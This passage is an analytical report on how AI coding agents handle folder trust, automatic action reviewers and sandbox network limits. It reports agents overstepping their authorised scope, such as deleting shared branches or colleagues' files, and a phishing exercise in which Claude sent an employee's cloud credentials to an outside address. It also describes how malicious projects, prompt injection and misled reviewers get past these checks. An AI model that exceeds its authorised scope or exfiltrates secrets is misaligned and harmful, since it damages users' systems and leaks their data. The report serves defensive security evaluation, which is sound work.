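All four wait for the user to answer before starting the servers, which protects anyone who refuses. But a developer who presses Enter without reading the dialog accepts it. Visual Studio Code now opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode without asking, so it protects that developer too.

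### How Claude Code's dialog became less specific

Before version 2.1, Claude Code warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code. Users could trust everything, trust the folder but leave its MCP servers off, or refuse. The newer dialog reads, "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you ...", followed by a notice that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". That wording understates the risk, since an MCP server can reach files anywhere on the machine.

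The update kept Claude Code's trust dialog but weakened its protection by removing the middle choice, which let developers work on unfamiliar code without starting its servers. People skip long warnings, which is a reason to keep the question short, but a shorter dialog could still have included that choice.

Anthropic repaired the trust check one report at a time. In October 2025 it stopped MCP servers from starting before the user had answered the dialog. In January 2026 it stopped projects from redirecting the agent's traffic to an attacker. In March it fixed a flaw that let a project select bypass mode and make the dialog disappear. Utevsky argues that Anthropic should have reviewed every setting a project can supply, instead of fixing only the ones researchers reported.

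Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in late May, describes a more general fix. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had consented to anything. Each time, it fixed the problem by waiting to read the project's configuration until the user had accepted the trust dialog. The rule is sound, but it covers only what happens before the user answers the dialog.

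Anthropic doesn't treat a user's answer to the trust dialog as sufficient for every request a project makes. If a project asks for bypass mode, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. Utevsky found no second warning for a project that approves its own MCP servers, although those servers can be any program an attacker chooses. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence on one of them.

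### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic declined Utevsky's report as outside its threat model, the set of dangers it designs the product to resist. Its argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing in a project runs until the user has answered the trust dialog.
2. A user who accepts the dialog trusts the project.
3. Trusting a project includes agreeing to everything its files configure the agent to do.
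4. Therefore, whatever the project starts afterwards runs with the user's consent.

Researchers mainly reject the third premise. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic may decide where its security boundary lies, but argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside it. On this view, the user hasn't agreed to let programs start at once and read everything else on the computer, because consent requires knowing what will run.

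The best defence of the third premise is that developers regularly run strangers' code anyway. Anthropic observes that the average Claude Code user already runs "npm install", the command that adds JavaScript packages to a project, on untrusted sources several times a week. If that command can also run a stranger's code, accepting the trust dialog adds little new danger. This defence is weaker for someone who only wants to read a project, and Anthropic's example of an early flaw involves a developer who downloads code to review it. The comparison is also getting weaker because npm will, by default, stop running scripts from the packages it installs, according to a news item in SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*.

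Consent also becomes less convincing over time. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes reports the firm sent to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. All three companies' agents kept treating a folder as trusted after the contents the user had seen were changed. If a colleague, or an intruder using a colleague's account, later changed which programs the project started, the agent ran the new ones without asking again.

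All three companies closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic held that trusting a project means trusting its contents as they change, and that developers should rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI also said that the user had already trusted the project, and that asking again could cause approval fatigue, especially if several tools each prompted the user about the same change. Google classified the behaviour as intended.

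Mindgard answers that the people who can change a project in July may not have been on it when the user accepted in January. A reviewer can also miss one altered word in a change to forty files. On fatigue, Mindgard argues that this kind of configuration stays the same for months, so the extra question would rarely appear. It gives no measurements, and a busy shared project might change more often. Still, OpenAI's objection applies much better to prompts that appear every few minutes than to one that appears a few times a year.

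Anthropic warns that a remotely hosted tool can change after a user approves it, so the original decision to trust it "may no longer apply". It contrasts this with a locally installed tool, which stays the same unless the user updates it. A shared project is stored locally, but it changes whenever a developer downloads colleagues' work, so in this respect it is more like the remote tool.

Asking users to confirm their trust again is also practical. When researchers reported a similar flaw in Cursor's editor in 2025, the company treated it as a vulnerability and released a fix within 13 days. Visual Studio Code asks users to confirm their trust in an MCP server whenever its configuration changes.

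Cursor's command-line agent handles folder trust more loosely. In *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a thread on Cursor's forum about avoiding repeated trust questions, one reply recommends trusting the parent folder that holds all of a developer's projects. The agent then won't ask about any project in that folder, including projects added later, which the developer will have trusted before being able to review them.

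### What the companies changed afterwards

OpenAI has since adopted part of Mindgard's remedy. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, a user's trust in a hook (an automatic command) applies only to its exact definition, so Codex skips a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex also ignores several settings when they come from a project's files, including three of the five that Mindgard named as security risks. OpenAI hasn't said whether Mindgard's report prompted either change.

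The new check has gaps. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) reports that a project's MCP servers still started once the user trusted the folder, with no separate review. The check also covers only the hook's definition, so if the hook runs a script stored in the project, someone can change the script without triggering a new review.

Changes to Claude Code have been more piecemeal. A March release fixed a fault that silently turned on all of a project's MCP servers at first run, according to Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026). Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for these servers, although some sessions skip it. The prompt is a real improvement only if a project can't be set up to approve its own servers in advance, but Utevsky tested a later release and found that this was possible.

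Datadog Security Labs found no equivalent of Codex's hook review in Claude Code and showed another way for a trusted project to run code at startup. Anthropic's release notes (2026) show that it was still adding trust checks one feature at a time. On 30 October, a code-review command began checking trust before it ran another program. A week later, any extra folder a user added to a session needed its own accepted trust dialog before it could register new plugin sources.

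Attackers have used trusted projects in this way. Datadog describes three malicious software packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which then ran whenever a developer reopened the affected project.

### Automated runs have nobody to ask

Many companies run agents on servers that automatically check each proposed change to their software. Nobody is at the screen, so Claude Code shows no trust dialog. When Utevsky tried this on a test project, the project's MCP server started anyway and sent out the secrets available to the machine, including one the researchers had planted.

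This is the hardest case for the consent argument, because its first premise is false here. On a public project, the proposed change may come from a stranger and may not have existed when someone set up the automation. This weakens the reply Anthropic could make, that whoever set it up had consented.

Gemini CLI used to trust folders automatically in automated runs, when nobody was present. On 24 April 2026, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* in the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) announced that it would now require an explicit decision. The notice rated the problem 10.0 out of 10 for severity and warned that the change could break customers' existing automation. Google accepted that risk about two months after Mindgard reported to it that a folder, once trusted, stays trusted. The change is consistent with Google's decision on that report if Google thinks the user must be asked, but only once.

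Other agents have borrowed Google's design. Qwen's *Trusted Folders*, the documentation for Alibaba's agent, shares whole sentences with Google's *Trusted Folders*, which is much stronger evidence of copying than a similar feature would be. IBM's Bob Shell has a similar trust feature, but IBM's *Trusted folders* says that automated runs still trust any folder that nobody has made a decision about. Google abandoned that default as a critical flaw. If IBM copied Google's design, it did not copy the correction.

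### Why nobody owns the flaw

Private reports to a company work best when a product fails to do what its maker promised, as with the escape from Cursor's sandbox. The four agents in Utevsky's comparison worked roughly as their makers intended, and each company could point to three rivals whose products behaved the same way.

Adversa AI first reported the problem to Anthropic alone, and tested the other three agents after Anthropic responded. It then concluded that separate reports no longer made sense, because a researcher can disclose a vulnerability to a vendor, "but not a convention", so it published its findings instead. When a company declines a report like this, it has no fix to announce that customers could demand.

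Private reports can still lead companies to fix a flaw that several products share. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a flaw in which a user approved an edit to a harmless file and the agent changed a sensitive file elsewhere. The security firm reported it to six companies. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed it. Two smaller companies, Augment and Windsurf, acknowledged the report and then stopped responding. Anthropic disputed the report, arguing that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit is responsible for that decision, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*.

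Wiz probably had more success because the dialogs it reported gave false information. A company can recognise a wrong filename as its own bug, whatever its rivals do. A trust dialog that omits MCP servers is only incomplete, and companies can reasonably disagree about how much it should include. Private reports are therefore better suited to correcting false dialogs than to setting a minimum for what every dialog must disclose. Rivals would have to agree on that minimum, or a large customer would have to require it.

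Employers can already protect their developers by using managed settings to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers, but few seem to do so. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* that the firm had not often seen companies lock these settings securely.

Neither side appears to have tested what developers understand when they accept a trust dialog. Researchers could randomly assign developers to a generic dialog like Claude Code's or one that lists the servers, like Gemini CLI's, and give each person a mix of harmless and suspicious projects. They would record which projects people accepted, then ask what they had expected to start running. If 20% of developers refused a particular suspicious project under the generic dialog and 40% refused it under the detailed one, about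 80 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If most people who accepted the generic dialog knew that the project's programs would start and could reach the rest of the machine, the companies would be right to treat acceptance as consent. If they didn't know, and the list led more of them to refuse suspicious projects, the researchers would be right that the missing information matters. If people accepted suspicious projects as often with the list as without it, better wording would not protect them, and agents would need to leave a project's servers off until the user chose to start them.

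## Whether automatic reviewers protect better than permission prompts

During 2026, Cursor and Anthropic replaced permission prompts with an automatic reviewer for most new users. Whether the new default is safer depends on how carefully people were answering the prompts. A reviewer that catches four in five dangerous actions is probably worse than a developer who reads every request, but much better than one who approves everything. The evidence suggests that a reviewer protects most developers better than prompts do when a command is plainly dangerous. Reviewers do badly when the danger depends on a limit the user never stated, though it isn't clear that prompts would do better.

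### How a reviewer decides on one action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent finds branches on the company's shared server that look abandoned and proposes a command to delete them. Anthropic gives a similar case, adapted from its own incident log, as an example of what auto mode should stop.

Claude Code first checks whether an action needs review. Reading and searching don't, and neither does anything allowed by a narrow rule the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Edits to files inside the project also skip the reviewer, because developers can usually inspect and reverse them. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

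The reviewer is a model that works in two stages. It first decides quickly whether to block each action, leaning towards blocking, and then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the quick stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

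The reviewer should block the branch command, because it is told to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and this developer never mentioned the shared server. Claude Code then explains the block to the agent and tells it to find a safer approach, such as deleting only the developer's local copies. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is there to ask.

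Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the reviewer. It removes the returned text because attackers can plant instructions in it. As a result, the reviewer can't check whether the agent found a job number in a search result or made it up. A separate check scans the returned text and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

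OpenAI's Codex uses its reviewer only when the agent needs to do something the sandbox blocks, such as writing to a folder outside the permitted ones or reaching a blocked network address. The request then goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. This reviewer can see shortened tool outputs and look things up without changing anything. If it refuses, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer considers it again and can still refuse.

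Each design has a gap. Codex's reviewer never checks actions that the sandbox allows, even harmful ones. Claude Code's reviewer checks most shell commands but not ordinary edits to project files. Cursor's agent can prompt the user to approve a blocked action, and Cursor warns that its reviewer is "not a security boundary".

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence is an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired by a research vendor for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran if they did. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

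| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, so a person who isn't paying attention adds almost nothing as a second check.

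Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The decline is still consistent with approval fatigue. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reviews of code written by agents. People who reviewed more than one agent's work came to approve nine or ten percentage points more of it, whichever agent had written it. That suggests the reviewers had changed, although all the agents may have improved over the same period.

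The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers do, because they were paid to work in a disposable environment where they had little to lose. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust their scrutiny to the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, their trust in the agent and the time they have. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. To match auto mode, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times the share the testers caught. Some surely do, but most probably don't, given how many write blanket rules or start in bypass mode.

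The choice of commands probably helped auto mode too. Anthropic describes them as clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. The 17% miss rate from March comes from only 52 real mistakes of this kind, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had caught and refused them.

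### Flagged sessions and simulated attacks

An experiment with planted commands can't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary work, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and all came from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm (level 7 or above on a ten-point scale) that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

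These are shares of flagged sessions only. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, perhaps because those sessions run longer, auto mode would have a slightly higher rate of serious harm per session despite its lower share. Auto mode was also still optional, and the people who turned it on may have been doing different work.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. In a two-week pilot, Apollo gave Anthropic examples of successful attacks and advice on stopping them. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version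 had caught.

Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are the fairer test, because Anthropic could tune the reviewer to the ones Apollo had shared. If the reviewer had initially missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the reported changes would have reduced that to just under 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks.

OpenAI published its own evaluation in April, when Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4. For it, Trębacz and colleagues relied mainly on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent overstepped on its own initiative. Among actions caused by prompt injection, it refused 99.3% of those that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included other attacks, such as destructive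 deletions, though they judged that many of the missed actions weren't serious enough to block.

In a harder test, Auto-review refused at least one action in 96.1% of sessions, but not necessarily the harmful one. To measure usability, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. That shows it rarely gets in the way, but agreeing with staff isn't a sign of good judgment if they were approving carelessly. OpenAI didn't publish a test of how people handle the dangerous cases, so its figures don't show whether Auto-review protects better than prompts.

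### What each catch rate lets through

Suppose a team's agents propose 100,000 actions that need a decision, and one in every 1,000 is dangerous. The table applies the published catch rates to those 100 dangerous actions, although the rates come from tests of different difficulty.

| Who decides | Share caught | Dangerous actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 0% | 100 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | about 5% | 95 |
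| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 86 |
| Auto mode, real mistakes | 83% | 17 |
| Auto mode, testers' commands | 89% | 11 |
| Auto-review, synthetic overreach | 90.3% | 10 |

If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large, but their ratios would stay the same. The ratios would change if people let agents do more once the prompts are gone. At an 89% catch rate, the team would have to run nearly eight times as many actions for auto mode to let through as many dangerous ones as the testers would have with the original number. At 83%, it would have to run about five times as many.

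Auto mode would also block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions, at Anthropic's rate of 0.4%, so more than four in five blocks would be mistakes. After most of these, the agent would only have to try again. But users who often see a reviewer block harmless actions may start overriding it without looking, which would be a new form of approval fatigue.

Codex's reviewer can catch only the actions sent to it, which were about 7% of the 10,000 actions in OpenAI's example. The sandbox prevents many kinds of harm, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting a file it has permission to change. If 20 of the team's 100 dangerous actions were deletions like this, all 20 would run without review. Even with a catch rate above 90%, auto-review would miss about eight of the other 80, so about 28 dangerous actions would run in total.

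### Limits the user never stated

Wang and colleagues argue that people must take part in decisions about an agent's security. The central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what the user wants.
2. Users leave part of what they want out of their instructions.
3. A reviewing model can't recover information that nobody has given it.
4. Therefore, it will get some decisions wrong, however capable it is.

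They add that the reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer too. Their April survey found no product that relied on a model to judge intent, but Anthropic had released a preview of auto mode in March, and OpenAI and Cursor released similar reviewers by the end of May.

Automatic reviewers can be misled. OpenAI's testers found ways to get Auto-review to approve commands it should have refused, and the company doesn't expect such a system ever to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic reduces the risk by hiding tool outputs from its reviewer, but this also removes useful evidence. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 14.8% of benchmark tasks still ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approval, though the tests used other companies' models in place of Claude.

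Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Claude Code's auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They built AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks that make the user's goal clear but deliberately leave vague exactly what the agent may change. Claude Code with auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which bypassed the reviewer. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it allowed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

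Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. Their figure measures performance on hard cases, so we can't use it to estimate how often auto mode fails in normal use.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, published in November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on the same tasks. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 excessive actions, the reviewer in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 28 of 35, and Codex's approved 78 of 84. In this test, Codex needed approval even for changes inside its sandbox, which it doesn't need by default. None of the three reviewers blocked excessive actions significantly more often than acceptable ones.

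Missing information explains most of these failures. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of work tickets. The benchmark allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so, and the agent proposes deleting a colleague's. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the agent's tool results. The reviewer may not have been wrong to approve them, since a new employee with the same instructions might have deleted the same files.

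More capable models didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's reviewer a stronger model, it missed just one of the 24 excessive actions, but only because the model refused to answer at the second stage, which Claude Code treats as a block. It also blocked far more harmless actions. Stating the permitted scope in each request worked much better. Miss rates on the 132 actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer acceptable actions.

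Stating the scope also changed what the agents tried to do. When they repeated the tasks with written limits, none proposed an excessive action in 384 runs. The reviewers still had some weaknesses. In one run, Codex's reviewer judged that 30 medium-risk actions had little authorisation but approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

These results support Wang and colleagues' argument about missing information, but they don't show that permission prompts work better, because nobody tested people on the same tasks. A developer probably knows not to delete a colleague's files, but that knowledge helps only if the prompt shows who owns them and the developer reads it. Asking the user about limits once, before work starts, would use what they know without a prompt for every action. Wang and colleagues similarly recommend having a model identify ambiguities in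 the task so that the user can settle them in advance.

### Rules that users write themselves

Users could also set limits once and apply them to every task. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned tasks; in one, the agent sought to read bank transactions to help budget for a trip. One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

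People who answered every permission prompt blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions. Those with an automatic reviewer blocked 53.9%, and those who wrote their own rules blocked about 40%. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision until the agent tried to act. When it then asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. The gap between the rules and the prompts remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rules and the reviewer did not.

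The reviewer group's result is weak evidence about auto mode because Yan's reviewer couldn't block anything. It correctly sent all seven excessive actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A reviewer with the power to block would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the tasks required.

People in Yan's study blocked a much larger share of bad requests than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers blocked, so that figure is not a fixed limit on human attention. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. People seem to do better when prompts are rare, clear and often worth refusing, although these participants also had nothing real at stake.

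Yan's findings make it less likely that ordinary users would get the full benefit of stating limits in advance. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were always complete. People writing their own may leave out the rule that matters, or choose "ask" and put off the decision.

### How companies moved people to the new default

By late November, Anthropic had made auto mode the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code on every plan. The exceptions include organisations with settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval. Claude Code shows a notice the first time it starts someone in auto mode by default. It may also show a one-time prompt offering to switch people who had chosen another mode.

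Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. To follow that advice, users have to anticipate the risky step and change modes before it happens.

Cursor promoted its automatic reviewer inside its permission prompts. In *Run mode not respected*, Paul_Boudreaux, a user who had chosen to manually approve every action outside a short list of trusted ones, complained about a June 2026 version of the editor. When the agent asked to run a command, the prompt included a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". Clicking Run approved the command and also switched the user's general setting to Auto-review.

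A reply on the forum called the box "an intentional nudge" to introduce the new mode. It conceded that letting one approval change a general setting didn't make consent clear enough, and said Cursor would remember when someone unticked the box. Auto-review does still check risky actions, as the reply pointed out, and many users may be safer with it. But companies justify automatic reviewers by saying that people approve prompts without reading them. If so, leaving a box ticked is poor evidence that someone wanted to change who reviews their agent.

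## Why limits on network access differ from product to product

An automatic reviewer helps little when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026, during a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup work and asked them to run it. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the employee had supplied the prompt, a check on whether the agent was following the user's wishes would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have prevented this, such as a network limit that blocks the upload regardless of who requested it.

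Most makers of coding agents offer limits on network access and describe them as valuable. But a developer who installs several agents and keeps the default settings gets very different protection from each.

### Why a sandbox needs two kinds of limit

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that a sandbox must limit both file and network access to be effective. Without network limits, an agent that obeys an attacker can send away anything it can read, and without file limits, it may be able to change the computer's settings to give itself a connection.

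The network limit is the main protection for passwords and other secrets, because the default file limits mainly restrict writing. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user lists the ones to protect. Cursor's agent can also read files outside the project without asking, although Cursor added a stricter setting on 1 October 2026. These defaults stop an agent from damaging files outside the project, but the network limit is needed to stop it from sending their contents to a stranger.

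Claude Code's sandbox shows how a list of allowed addresses works. Suppose a developer has turned the sandbox on and chosen manual approval, and Claude runs a command that downloads a file from a website. Anthropic documents these steps:

1. The command has no direct route to the internet. The operating system lets it connect only to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on.
2. The proxy compares the website's name with a list of allowed addresses and a list of denied ones. The allowed list starts empty.
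3. If the name is on the denied list, the proxy refuses the connection. If it is on neither list, the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer, who can refuse, allow the site for this session or allow it permanently.
4. Once the site has permission, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the developer's own machine, and otherwise makes the connection.

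By default, the proxy checks where data is going but doesn't read encrypted contents, so an allowed site can receive anything the agent is able to send it. Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The flaw let files leave through an address the product needed to function. Anthropic fixed it and now thinks of each entry on the list of allowed sites as a "capability grant".

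### What each product does with its settings untouched

The table below uses the companies' 2026 documentation. For Codex, it combines OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* from May with *Permissions* from July. *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that also keeps the network off until the user enables it. The entry for Google's agent draws on *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* from August. WSL2 is a Windows feature that runs Linux programs.

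| Product | Is there a sandbox? | On at first launch? | Is the network closed? | Who can open it? | Operating systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (May to July) | Yes | Yes | Yes | The user, within any limits an employer sets | macOS, Linux, WSL2, Windows |
| Claude Code (October) | Yes, for shell commands | No | Only after the user turns the sandbox on | The user or auto mode's reviewer, within any limits an employer sets | macOS, Linux, WSL2 |
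| Cursor (November) | Yes, for shell commands | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Partly, with nearly 100 listed addresses open | The user or the automatic reviewer, within any limits an employer sets | macOS and Linux, at least |
| Gemini CLI (August) | Yes | No | No, even in the default macOS sandbox | Already open, though the user can choose a profile that sends traffic through a proxy | macOS, and systems with Docker or Podman |
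| GitHub Copilot (September) | In preview | Depends on the editor and the employer | Depends on the policy in force | An administrator, where the employer manages the sandbox | Varies by editor, experimental on Windows in Visual Studio Code |

Copilot is the hardest to classify because its sandbox is still a preview. A Mintlify-hosted copy of Google's documentation lists a command-line flag, an environment variable and a settings entry as the ways to turn on Gemini CLI's sandbox.

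Descriptions of these products can mislead. In May, Anthropic wrote that in Claude Code's sandbox "network is denied by default", which is accurate but applies only to people who have turned the sandbox on. In September, Cursor's security page still said that terminal commands need the user's approval by default, but its newer page on run modes explains that many commands now run in the sandbox without approval.

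### Installing one software package

Suppose a developer asks each agent to add a calendar library to a JavaScript project. The agent runs "npm install", which downloads the library from a public registry and may also run scripts included with it. If an attacker has tampered with the library, those scripts could be malicious.

In Codex, the command starts inside the sandbox and can't reach the registry, so Codex prompts the developer to approve it. In the cloud version, according to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts run first with full internet access and can install the libraries a project is known to need. Codex then removes any secrets the setup used, and the agent starts work, offline by default. This avoids a prompt for every library, but if the agent later needs another one, it can't download it unless the user has turned on internet access.

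Claude Code starts most new users in auto mode with the sandbox off, so an automatic reviewer decides whether to run a command such as a package install. If the reviewer allows the install, the package's scripts can read the developer's files and contact any address. With the sandbox on, Claude would name the package registry alongside the command, and the reviewer's approval would open only that address, for that command alone. This limit is much tighter, but it applies only to people who turn on the sandbox.

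Cursor's list of allowed sites includes the main package registries for JavaScript and Python, so Cursor can install packages without a prompt. The installation scripts stay inside the sandbox, where they can't write outside approved folders or contact an unlisted site. But the list also includes GitHub and several cloud storage services, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing a site as broad as GitHub can let an attacker send stolen data there.

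Gemini CLI does not limit where the installation can connect. Turning on the default macOS sandbox would prevent the scripts from writing outside the project folder, but they could still read many files outside it and contact any address. The sandbox would therefore help much more against scripts that delete files than against scripts that steal them. In Visual Studio Code, Copilot prompts for approval before running the installation. If the preview sandbox is off, an approved installation runs with the developer's own access.

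Codex's default protects data best, but it interrupts developers for a very common task. Cursor's default avoids the interruption by allowing access to sites that developers are expected to need, which adds some risk of leaks.

### Why a sandbox that cut prompts by 84% is still off

Anthropic found that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. It introduced the sandbox in October 2025 as a feature for users to turn on, and a year later it was still off by default in Claude Code. This is hard to explain if convenience decides which defaults spread.

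Caution explains why the sandbox was optional at first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) presented it as a research preview, and companies often keep new software optional until they know what it breaks. But a year is a long time for a preview. Auto mode, by comparison, went from preview to default in about five months.

A count of prompts also leaves out the work that a sandbox prevents. Anthropic's documentation lists Docker, which many developers use to run software in containers, as incompatible with the sandbox. Most database programs can't connect through its proxy, even to an allowed address. The web development firm makandra wanted Claude to run tests that use a database, so its card *Claude Code Sandbox* recommends loosening the sandbox's connection settings and calls the added risk acceptable. An Anthropic employee whose tests don't need Docker or a database would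 see only the sandbox's benefit.

Operating systems are another obstacle. Linux users must install two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu can need further configuration. Anthropic said in May that it planned to support Windows directly, but in October Claude Code still ran commands there without a sandbox. When the sandbox can't start, Claude Code carries on without it unless the user has set it to stop. If Anthropic turned the sandbox on for everyone, some users would believe it was protecting them when it wasn't running.

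OpenAI's example shows that a company can take on this work. Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access* reports that the Codex team lacked a robust sandbox for Windows, faced a choice between giving the agent too much access and making it much less useful, and built its own sandbox. OpenAI had a stronger reason to do so than Anthropic, because Codex decides when to ask the user largely by whether an action crosses the sandbox's boundary. Without a sandbox on Windows, OpenAI would have needed a different approval system there. Anthropic's Claude Code began with permission prompts and added a sandbox later, so it can work without one.

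Auto mode then gave Anthropic an easier way to remove permission prompts. It works on every operating system and doesn't block database connections. Anthropic describes it as a substitute where limits on the agent's environment aren't available. Once most new users had auto mode, they had little reason to look for the sandbox, even though it would have blocked uploads that a reviewer might approve.

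### Who controls the machine

Anthropic requires the boundary in some of its products. Claude Code on the web runs every session in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, with a default list of allowed addresses. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that limits both file and network access. Anthropic chose stricter defaults for these products than for Claude Code on a developer's own machine, even though it has the same engineers and the same view of the danger in each case.

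A general lack of concern for security is therefore a poor explanation of Claude Code's default. A better explanation is that Anthropic knows what is on its own servers and can build the virtual machine accordingly, while on a developer's laptop Claude Code has to work with whatever databases, containers and company software are already there.

Anthropic gives a different reason for Cowork, saying that office workers, unlike developers, can't be expected to judge a shell command. That reason has weakened, because Anthropic also says Claude Code's users developed approval fatigue within weeks.

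Control of the machine also helps explain why OpenAI's staff don't use the public default. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a company policy that lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI can write this list because it knows which sites its own engineers use. For a stranger's laptop, it must either block every site or guess which ones to allow, as Cursor did.

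The other explanations account less well for these differences. Anthropic's phishing exercise vividly showed what an open network allows, but eight months later the company had not changed Claude Code's default. US agencies recommended address lists only in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test powerful agents, so their advice can't explain settings that were already in place.

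### What a strict default costs

Companies that leave network access open usually have to guess how much useful work closing it would prevent. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 difficult tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The study tested 12 pairings of an AI model with the agent software around it. Each pairing tried every task three times at each of three levels of restriction.

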